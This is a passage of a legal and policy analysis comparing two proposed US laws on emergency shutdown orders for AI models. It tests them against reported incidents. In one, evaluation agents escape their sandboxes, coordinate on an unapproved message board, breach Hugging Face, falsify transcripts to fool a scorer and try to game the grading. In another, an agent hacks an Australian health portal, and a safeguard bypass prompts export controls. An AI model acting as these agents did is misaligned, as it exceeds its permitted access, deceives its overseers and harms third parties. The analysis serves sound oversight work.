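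| Tests show that a model on sale gives users unpublished help with making a nerve agent, but nobody has used it | No | Yes |
| An agent attacks a power grid that nobody told it to attack, with no blackout so far | Yes | Yes, if a blackout could seriously hurt more than 50 people |
| A model's false reports wipe $2 billion off a company's share price | Possibly | No |

The most worrying gap in the AI Kill Switch Act concerns a model that helps users make a nerve agent when they ask, without hiding anything. Once a real user had obtained this help, the Secretary of Homeland Security might argue that the model had disobeyed its developer in a high-stakes context. But discovering the behavior in testing would not count, so the Secretary could have convincing evidence of the danger and no power to issue an order.

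Waiting for an event has the advantage that people can check whether it happened. A forecast is much harder to check, even afterwards. If Commerce suspended a model and no disaster followed, the department could say the order had worked and the company could say there had never been any danger. Officials may also lean towards stopping too much, because the public would blame them for a disaster they allowed but would hardly notice a useful product they kept off the market.

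The AI Kill Switch Act could also lead to needless orders because a harmless event can meet its conditions for issuing one. OpenAI has described an internal model, built to work for long periods, that often kept trying when it hit a restriction and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was meant to run. One example came from an internal evaluation, which the testing exclusion would probably cover. The same behaviour during ordinary work could count as a loss-of-control scenario even if it harmed no one. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes the company as saying that it paused access, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. A government order seems unlikely to have added anything to these steps.

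### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for both bills because it began as a test but reached another company's servers.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company was measuring how well its models could attack software. It tested a research model that it did not intend to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, which was running with reduced safeguards. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, cut off from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems.

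Starting on 8 July, agents got past these controls and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained credentials and copied some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

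Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and looked for ways to trick the program that scored them.

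Even if OpenAI met the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test, the Act might not cover the unreleased research model. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion, and OpenAI was already selling it.

Two kinds of covered incident are easy to rule out. OpenAI's account of how it stopped the evaluations describes no resistance from the agents, so they apparently did not interfere with a shutdown. The breach killed nobody, and the damage seems to have been less than $100 million, even including the cost of the investigations.

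It is less clear whether the concealment condition has been met. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, by making it look as if they had run a different command. They did this because they expected the scoring program to read the transcripts, though it did not. A program that grades answers is not obviously a "monitoring mechanism", but people and software that monitor agents also rely on transcripts, and the bill does not require that the system meant to deceive a monitor in particular.

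Whether there was a loss-of-control scenario depends on the agents' goal. OpenAI could argue that they pursued the goal it had given them, passing the test, by means it had not intended. Its technical report describes the agents' actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluations, and its shorter summary lists looking up solutions online as a main cause. But METR concluded that the attack seemed mostly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked. That is much closer to an unintended goal, because OpenAI wanted to measure whether its models could exploit a program, not whether they could cheat the measurement. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. The loss-of-control definition therefore seems to fit, unless the testing exclusion applies.

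### Whether an escaped test is still a test

The AI Kill Switch Act defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions and uses an adversarial method to find problems. The environment was no longer controlled once the agents were inside Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have to rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

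It would have a decent textual argument. If red-teaming is structured testing *in a controlled environment*, some structured testing must happen outside one, or the requirement would be pointless. A company might, for example, try a model on a few hundred real customers under close supervision. OpenAI could add that ExploitGym is a published test of hacking ability, and that the company had removed safeguards to learn what the models could do. A company that faced a shutdown order whenever a test went wrong might run fewer difficult tests, which would make everyone less safe.

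But the exclusion depends on where the *incident* happens, so it does not cover an incident outside the test just because the agent was being tested. The word "structured" implies that somebody has planned what the system will attack and under which rules. OpenAI had planned an attack on practice targets, not on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. METR found agents joining the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

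OpenAI's reading would also have an absurd result. If escaped agents shut down a hospital and ten people died, there would be no covered incident, because the agents had started in an evaluation. Excluding tests makes sense because companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour in them and nobody outside gets hurt, but that reason no longer applies once the system reaches somebody else's computers. A court would probably find that a covered incident had occurred.

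On this reading, the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left their sandboxes, three days before they reached Hugging Face. It would still cover what they did inside them. If the falsified transcripts never left the test environment, they would not count as concealment, and the Secretary would have to rely on loss of control alone. Congress could settle the matter by limiting the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside an environment the company controls.

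An earlier covered incident may have occurred, which would avoid this argument. In May, during training runs, OpenAI's agents had already found ways to communicate and reach the internet against the company's restrictions, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. Training does not clearly count as testing, because its purpose is to change the model, although developers do score a model's attempts during training. If the company "became aware" of a covered incident on 26 May, its 15-day deadline for telling the Secretary would have expired on 10 June, a month before the breach. OpenAI would probably reply that nobody then understood what the activity meant, and the bill does not specify whose awareness counts.

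### The breach as an imminent catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power does not exclude testing. It covers development and internal use, and an evaluation is surely one or the other. If the models were large enough, the breach also fits the listed kinds of incident, because the agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack that no human directed.

The size of the possible harm is the difficult part. The breach itself caused far less harm than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in losses, but the Secretary would have to judge what might happen next. On 12 July, agents had extensive access to a platform that distributes AI models to many other organisations. Tampering with those models could have spread the damage widely, and $1 billion would have been a plausible estimate. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and the published accounts do not suggest that they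 were trying to destroy anything. A finding that day would have been defensible but open to serious challenge.

The case for an order would have been much weaker two weeks later. OpenAI reports that it stopped all training and inference of the research model on 25 July, after locking down the model's weights. A past attack alone does not satisfy the FRONTIER Act, so Commerce would have needed evidence that OpenAI was about to restart the model unsafely or that its other models posed a similar danger.

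The Act would have been most useful before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. It made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

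An official who knew all this could have kept the evaluations suspended until OpenAI had shown that the sandboxes worked. But the official might not have known in time. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model. If the discovery on 5 July counted as one, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days, so its deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

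These reporting rules in the FRONTIER Act include a narrow exclusion for tests. A developer need not report that a model deceived it during "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on software, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion would probably not have applied. The exclusion also does not cover loss of control. It is a better example for Congress than the AI Kill Switch Act's blanket exclusion, because it excuses only the behaviour that the test was designed to elicit.

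### The Australian Medicare portal

A smaller breach had happened a few weeks earlier. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based partly on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

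OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company told Information Age that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

The AI Kill Switch Act fits this case less well than it fits the breach of Hugging Face. The harm was far too small to qualify, and the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, which was to find figures on medical spending. OpenAI did not intend the agent's method. The agent ignored refusals from the Australian government's web portal, but the bill protects only instructions from the developer or operator. The Secretary could argue that getting the data despite a refusal was a separate, unintended goal, but under that reading almost any misuse of a tool could count as a loss of control.

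The testing exclusion might also protect OpenAI better here. The company found the breach while reviewing evaluation and training runs. If the breach happened during an evaluation, the agent had not escaped from anything, because its task involved using the public internet. The case for treating the run as "structured testing" would be fairly strong, even though the portal's owners had not agreed to take part. If the breach happened during a training run, the exclusion would probably not apply.

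The FRONTIER Act's condition would be even harder to meet. Breaking into the portal without human direction might well count as a cyberattack, but reading file names and health statistics does not foreseeably injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. Commerce could use the breach as evidence of what the model might do to a more dangerous target, but the breach alone would not be enough.

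Nobody could have issued an order in June, because nobody had noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that his government was not notified until 10 September. If the breach had been a covered incident, the AI Kill Switch Act would have required OpenAI to tell the Secretary of Homeland Security by 27 August, but would not have required it to tell Australia.

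## Who issues the order, how long it lasts and how it is challenged

Under both bills, a single cabinet secretary decides whether to issue an order once an incident or danger meets the bill's condition. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order but lets the company challenge it in court immediately. Orders under the FRONTIER Act expire on a fixed date, though for up to 45 days the courts can do very little about them.

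### The officials involved

Under the US House text of the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security acts through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect computer networks and essential services. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, but neither can veto the order.

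Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce consults a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill makes clear that the Secretary can act without the Under Secretary's agreement. Commerce's existing under secretaries are presidential nominees who need Senate confirmation, but this one would depend on the Secretary for the appointment. Homeland Security's consultation is probably the better check because the two officials run separate organisations and may know things that the department doesn't, although they all work for the same president.

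### From order to court

| Step | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the order | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent |
| First challenge | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours | Application for a hearing within 10 days |
| Decision on that challenge | Within 5 days; no answer counts as a refusal | Within 30 days |
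| Effect of the challenge on the order | Order stays in force | Order stays in force |
| First court | D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days of the order | Federal district court in Washington, D.C., once there is a final order |
| End of the order | No date | At most 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which the Secretary can renew |

A company under an AI Kill Switch Act order can ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the bill does not require it to do so before challenging the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies. It probably should not do both at once, because the D.C. Circuit generally dismisses a case as premature if the same company is still waiting for the agency to reconsider. A company that urgently needs a court ruling may therefore do better not to ask for reconsideration.

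The court could suspend the order while it considered the case. Judges usually decide whether to do so by weighing the company's chance of winning, the harm to each side and the public interest, and they can decide within days. But an appeals court works from the agency's record rather than hearing witnesses, and the bill does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons or the evidence.

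The lack of an end date matters more as time passes. A company that needs four months to repair its model will by then have missed both the 48-hour and the 60-day deadlines, and the bill has no procedure for asking the Secretary to lift the order. The company could still ask, and could try to sue under general administrative law if the Secretary refused, but it would be much simpler for Congress to add an expiry date.

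Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can replace a provisional order with a final one after making a full written finding. The summary by Rep. Trahan's office gives the time limits of 45 and 90 days but omits some rules in the bill text that would significantly affect a company.

A provisional order can end early if the company asks for a hearing, because the order lapses seven days after the decision unless a final order has replaced it. The Secretary cannot issue a final order while the company's application is undecided. If the department failed to decide before the 45 days ran out, the order would end, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. Delay by the department therefore helps the company under the FRONTIER Act, whereas it hurts the company under the AI Kill Switch Act.

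The summary also omits the main limit on the courts. Until there is a final order, no court may review or pause a provisional one, except to hear a claim that the emergency power or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Commerce could therefore block a product launch for 45 days and let the order lapse without issuing a final one, and the company would never get ordinary review of Commerce's reasons.

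The company would at least get a hearing inside the Commerce Department, before an officer chosen by the Secretary. The department would have to hand over everything it had relied on, with no exception for classified material, which might discourage it from using intelligence that it could not safely share. It would also have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but in the federal rules on suspending government contractors it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low bar.

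The text allows the department to issue a final order once the Secretary has decided the company's application, even if the department lost the hearing. The drafters presumably assumed that the department would win, and a court could easily strike down a final order issued after it had lost.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the company meets the conditions written into it or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. If the company goes to court, the judge must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing. The judge may suspend a final order only after determining that it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is stricter than the usual test for a temporary pause.

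These rules may survive Trahan's planned rewrite. Lau and colleagues write that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Neither they nor Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) mentions any change to emergency orders.

### Fines compared with revenue

A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act, or up to $10 million per violation per day under the FRONTIER Act. In May 2026, Anthropic said its revenue run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) was over $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. The maximum fine would be about 16% of that daily revenue under the AI Kill Switch Act, and about 8% per violation under the FRONTIER Act.

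This understates what defiance would cost, because an order would often concern only one model and revenue is not profit. If the model brought in a quarter of the company's revenue, or $32 million a day, a $20 million fine could easily take all that was left after paying for the computers. Still, a very large company might decide the fine was worth paying for a few weeks, for instance to avoid losing customers to a rival.

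The same fine would be far more severe for a much smaller company. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies with as little as $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, and the maximum fine would be almost 15 times that daily amount. The Secretary must consider how serious the violation was and any good-faith efforts to comply, and would probably ask for less than the maximum. Setting the maximum as a percentage of revenue would deal with both problems.

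Under either bill, the Attorney General could also ask a judge to order compliance, and a company that disobeyed the judge would be in contempt of court, which can bring further fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the judge would have to grant the request if the company had violated the original order or was about to. The FRONTIER Act, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, also has criminal penalties. Anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order, or directed somebody else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. The risk of prison is likely to matter far more to an executive deciding whether to comply than the company's daily fine.

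A court might strike down the AI Kill Switch Act's procedure for imposing fines, which the Secretary of Homeland Security would set after a department hearing. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud have a right to a jury before they pay civil penalties. The department could reply that an AI safety rule is closer to the workplace safety rules in *Atlas Roofing* (1977), where the Court allowed an agency to fine employers without a jury. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the issue because the Attorney General has to collect its fines in federal court.

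### Acting before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. This usually requires a hearing first, but courts have long made an exception for emergencies. The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal law allowed inspectors to halt a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm, and mining companies argued that they were entitled to a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court disagreed, citing the need to act quickly and the remedies available afterwards. A company could ask for temporary relief, with an answer due within five days, and could then go to court.

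The AI Kill Switch Act has the same five-day period and also leads to court, so it would probably survive a challenge to the law as a whole. It is weaker than the mining law in one important way, because it does not require a hearing on the order. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) might partly fill this gap. The court held that a company the president had ordered to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. An AI company could argue for the same right soon after an emergency order, if not before it.

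The emergency exception also requires an actual emergency. A covered incident can be harmless or months old, so the Secretary could meet the bill's condition for an order even when there was plenty of time for a hearing. A court could strike down such an order without striking down the statute. Requiring notice unless delay would be dangerous, as the FRONTIER Act does, would prevent most of these cases.

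The FRONTIER Act does better on hearings. A company that applied on the last possible day would be due a decision 40 days after the order. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed regulators to suspend an indicted bank president even though he might wait 90 days for a decision. But a grand jury had already found probable cause against him, and an AI company would have no such independent check. The company could also lose a lot of money while it waited. An order that stopped all of Anthropic's sales for 45 days would cost it about $5.8 billion in revenue at the May rate.

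The bar on court review is the weakest part of section 8. Due process does not always require a judge within days if the agency's own hearing is fair, so a court might accept the bar for a short civil order. But if prosecutors charged an engineer with breaking a provisional order, she would have a strong argument that some court must be able to decide whether the order was lawful. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use an agency's order to prove part of a crime if defects in the agency's proceeding had deprived the defendant of any court review of the order.

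### Orders to clear a dangerous mine

Neither AI bill looks especially harsh compared with US mine safety law, which is separate from the law in *Hodel*. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an "imminent danger" must order the operator to withdraw everyone from the affected area except those needed to fix the problem. Inspectors have used this power for decades. The order doesn't need a judge's approval, and neither a court nor the reviewing commission may temporarily suspend it.

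But the mine law has some protections that the bills lack. It defines an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before somebody can remove it. A similar test, based on the time a repair would take, would fix much of the vagueness in the FRONTIER Act's definition. A mining company can also challenge an order before a review commission that is independent of the department whose inspector issued it. Under both AI bills, the department that issued the order hears the first complaint.

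Like a withdrawal order, an order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no fixed time limit. But a withdrawal order ends when an inspector determines that the danger has gone, and the Act has no equivalent rule. It could include one for a model that a company has repaired.

The comparison with mines has limits. An inspector can measure the gas in a tunnel or see a crack in its roof, and removing the miners protects them immediately. A dangerous tendency in a model is much harder to observe, and stopping the model may affect millions of people who had nothing to do with the danger. Both are reasons for more independent review than a mine operator gets.

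### Takings and free speech

A company might claim that an order is a taking of its property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. This claim would rarely succeed against a short order. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking and that courts should weigh the circumstances. Both bills leave the company owning its model weights. The claim would be stronger if an order lasted for years, particularly if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Even then, the usual remedy would be money from the government, not permission to put the product back on the market.

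Free speech could be a bigger obstacle, although courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output. The reason for the order would probably matter most. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because people were using it for prostitution, even though this also stopped the sale of books. An order against a model that broke into other people's computers looks similar, because the government would be responding to what the model did rather than to any opinion in its output.

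An order against a model because of its answers would be harder to defend. The government would still have a strong case if the answers were unpublished instructions for making a nerve agent, but not if they were claims about an election. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected. If judges saw a provisional order as this kind of censorship, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be very hard to justify. The exception for constitutional claims may not clearly cover a company that accepts the law and objects only to its own order, though courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

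### The exclusive-means clause

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other federal action taken wholly or substantially on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause would give the developer a predictable procedure and prevent officials from using another law to avoid the hearing.

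The events of June 2026 show why a developer would want this. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two models. Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and Commerce lifted the controls by the end of the month. The clause would have required Commerce to follow section 8 if it had acted because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce could have given a different reason, such as keeping useful technology from a foreign military, and a judge would then have had to decide whether that was the real reason.

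Informal pressure would be even harder to prevent. The same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The clause covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of restricting a model, which could include a request. But making a request unenforceable achieves little, because the government was not enforcing it and a developer might comply anyway to stay on good terms with officials.

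The clause could also interfere with the AI Kill Switch Act. Suppose Congress passed both bills as they stand, and an AI agent then attacked a power grid. The Secretary of Homeland Security could defend an order under the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to a covered incident that had already happened, but the obvious reason for issuing it would be to prevent an imminent disaster. The company could argue that only Commerce may act on that ground, since the AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8. The same argument might also complicate an FBI raid on the servers. Congress should state which power applies when a situation fits both, and exempt ordinary criminal investigations.

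### Political misuse

Whoever can stop an AI system has power over a major source of information. Thierer told *Reason* that a mandated kill switch over communications technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". *Reason* compares the AI Kill Switch Act to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared it could threaten speech. The comparison is imperfect because cutting off one company's chatbot leaves other chatbots and the rest of the internet available. But millions of people now ask a few models about politics, and an administration might care a great deal about the answers.

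An official who abused the AI Kill Switch Act for political reasons would probably hide the motive. One who disliked a chatbot's answers about the president could look for a trivial incident, such as an agent that hid one action from a monitor, and base the order on that. The order would have to be proportionate, and the D.C. Circuit could suspend it quickly. However, the threat of an order may be enough. A company that expects to lose a week's revenue before a court intervenes might agree to change the answers after a phone call from the official. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech, but a company has to be willing to sue and able to prove the threat.

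Officials can also abuse the power by sparing a company they favour. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about a chip buyer suspected of smuggling. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same office would decide whether to stop a model. Section 8 does not let anyone else force the office to act, and it adds no conflict-of-interest rule to those that already bind federal officials.

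The FRONTIER Act has more safeguards against an improper order than the AI Kill Switch Act. The Secretary must send every order to four committees of Congress within three days. The Secretary must also publish final orders, with redactions for secrets and security, but need not publish provisional ones. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for the report to Congress and does not require the Secretary to publish anything.

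Publicity helps most when somebody can act on it. A committee controlled by the president's opponents could summon the Secretary the same week, but one controlled by allies might ignore the order. Early access to a judge would be more dependable. When a federal judge issues a temporary order without hearing the other side, it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could similarly make these secretaries' orders expire after two weeks unless a court has reviewed the evidence. The government could still act within hours, and an administration facing a real emergency should be able to persuade a judge.

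### Whether the agencies have the staff

CISA knows a lot about cyberattacks and works with the companies that run power grids, hospitals and pipelines, which would help it judge how a shutdown might disrupt them. It has much less experience examining AI models or giving orders to private companies, since most of its work with them is voluntary. It also lost nearly a third of its workforce in 2025. The AI Kill Switch Act would nevertheless require it to write the shutdown rule within 90 days, answer a petition within five days and verify that a company had carried out an order.

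Commerce already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, points out that CAISI cannot regulate and argues that it doesn't need to, since it can supply methods for other officials to use. He wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI's technical staff. The June draft that preceded the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2029. The FRONTIER Act dropped that funding and authorises no comparable budget for the new Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, outside assessors and changes to models.

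The outside assessors would provide some of the missing expertise. But the developer chooses its assessor and presumably pays it, so the Secretary would need people who could tell whether the assessor was right. A shortage of such people could also weaken the finding. The bill requires a technical assessment only where Commerce has published methods, so if the department never published any, it could issue a final order without an assessment.

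Federal law requires at least four inspections of every underground mine each year, so an inspector who orders people out in an emergency often already knows the mine. Neither bill provides for federal inspectors to visit AI companies regularly. There are far fewer frontier developers than mines, so a few dozen well-paid specialists might be enough to follow them closely, but the government would have to hire those specialists before an emergency and compete with AI companies for them.

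## Powers the US government already has

In June 2026, before either House bill existed, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take two advanced AI models offline worldwide. The department used export controls, the rules on what people may send or disclose to foreigners. The shutdown does not settle whether Congress needs a new law, because the order did not require Anthropic to stop serving Americans, and most of the other existing powers have a similar gap.

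### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, and their report reached the government.

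On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

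Anthropic disabled both models for every user that night and left its other models running. Its staff then negotiated with Commerce officials for more than two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports, citing his letter, that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The controls lasted 18 days, and the outage lasted slightly longer because Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

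### Whether the order reached users in the United States

An American citizen in the United States could still have legally used Fable 5 after 12 June. Export rules do not treat citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, and CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general public shutdown. In legal terms, Anthropic ended Americans' access to the models.

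In practice, the company had little choice that evening. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so the company could have faced them for serving even a few foreigners by mistake.

It is less clear why the models had to stay off for Americans for the next two and a half weeks. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, raises the possibility that a complete shutdown also served a political purpose by making the disruption from the order obvious. Anthropic could perhaps have reopened Fable 5 for customers who proved their citizenship. But many customers are companies with foreign staff, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos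 5* (2026) notes that their internal tools and agents may send requests to a model automatically. Lutnick's exemption for the trusted organisations also covered their foreign employees, which suggests that separating staff by nationality was impractical even for them.

The order therefore caused a shutdown that it did not require, and the next one might not cause one. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. As companies get better at this, export orders become less useful for shutting down a system for everyone, because a developer that can identify its foreign users can keep serving Americans.

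### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for this concern, but the concern does not explain why Canadian civilians also needed a licence.

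Both grounds also require an export. Sending the model weights abroad would clearly be one, and showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably be a "deemed export", which the rules treat as a transfer to that person's home country. Ordinary users receive only the model's answers, not its weights. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that say remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce does not already have that power.

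The government could reply that a foreign rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because of how the rules treat ordinary software. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code (the version programmers write) counts as a deemed export, but giving them the version computers run does not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

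Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers could fit that definition. If Fable 5 told a foreigner how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might be an export. This would justify an order to block such answers. To justify cutting foreigners off from the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop these answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

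No court ruled on any of this. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Anthropic itself might have struggled to get full court review. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the general statute under which companies usually sue agencies, so a challenger mostly has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

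### Other statutes

A president who wanted to stop a model without using export controls would still need authority from a statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which no statute had authorised, even though the country was at war in Korea. The main statutes that might apply are described below.

| Power | What must be true first | Could it stop an American company serving Americans? |
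|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad | No, unless a foreign interest is involved |
| Commerce rules on technology supply chains | A foreign adversary's technology poses an unacceptable risk | Only if the model has such a link |
| Defense Production Act | National defence needs goods, services or facilities | Perhaps, by redirecting its computers |
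| Section 706 of the Communications Act | The president proclaims a war or threat of war, for wired networks | Perhaps, by closing its network connections |
| Procurement exclusion | A supplier poses a supply chain risk | Only in government work |
| Federal Trade Commission lawsuit | The company has probably broken consumer protection law, or is about to | Yes, if a judge agrees |

### Foreign threats and foreign technology

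The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis of most US sanctions. It lets the president block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest", after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the United States. The president could probably use it to stop an American developer from selling to particular foreigners. Remote access is easier to restrict under IEEPA than under export law, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

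The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is poorly suited to stopping a domestic AI service. A model that malfunctions in a Virginia data centre is not a foreign threat, and an American's subscription to it is not foreign property. The government could argue that a developer's foreign shareholders give foreigners an interest in everything it owns. A court would be unlikely to accept this argument, because it would let the president control nearly every large American company during any sanctions emergency.

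IEEPA also has an exception for "informational materials", which Congress added to protect the exchange of books, films and similar works with other countries. In 2020, federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to use the act against TikTok, partly because of this exception. A chatbot's written answers also look like informational materials, but the exception would offer less protection to an AI agent that breaks into computers.

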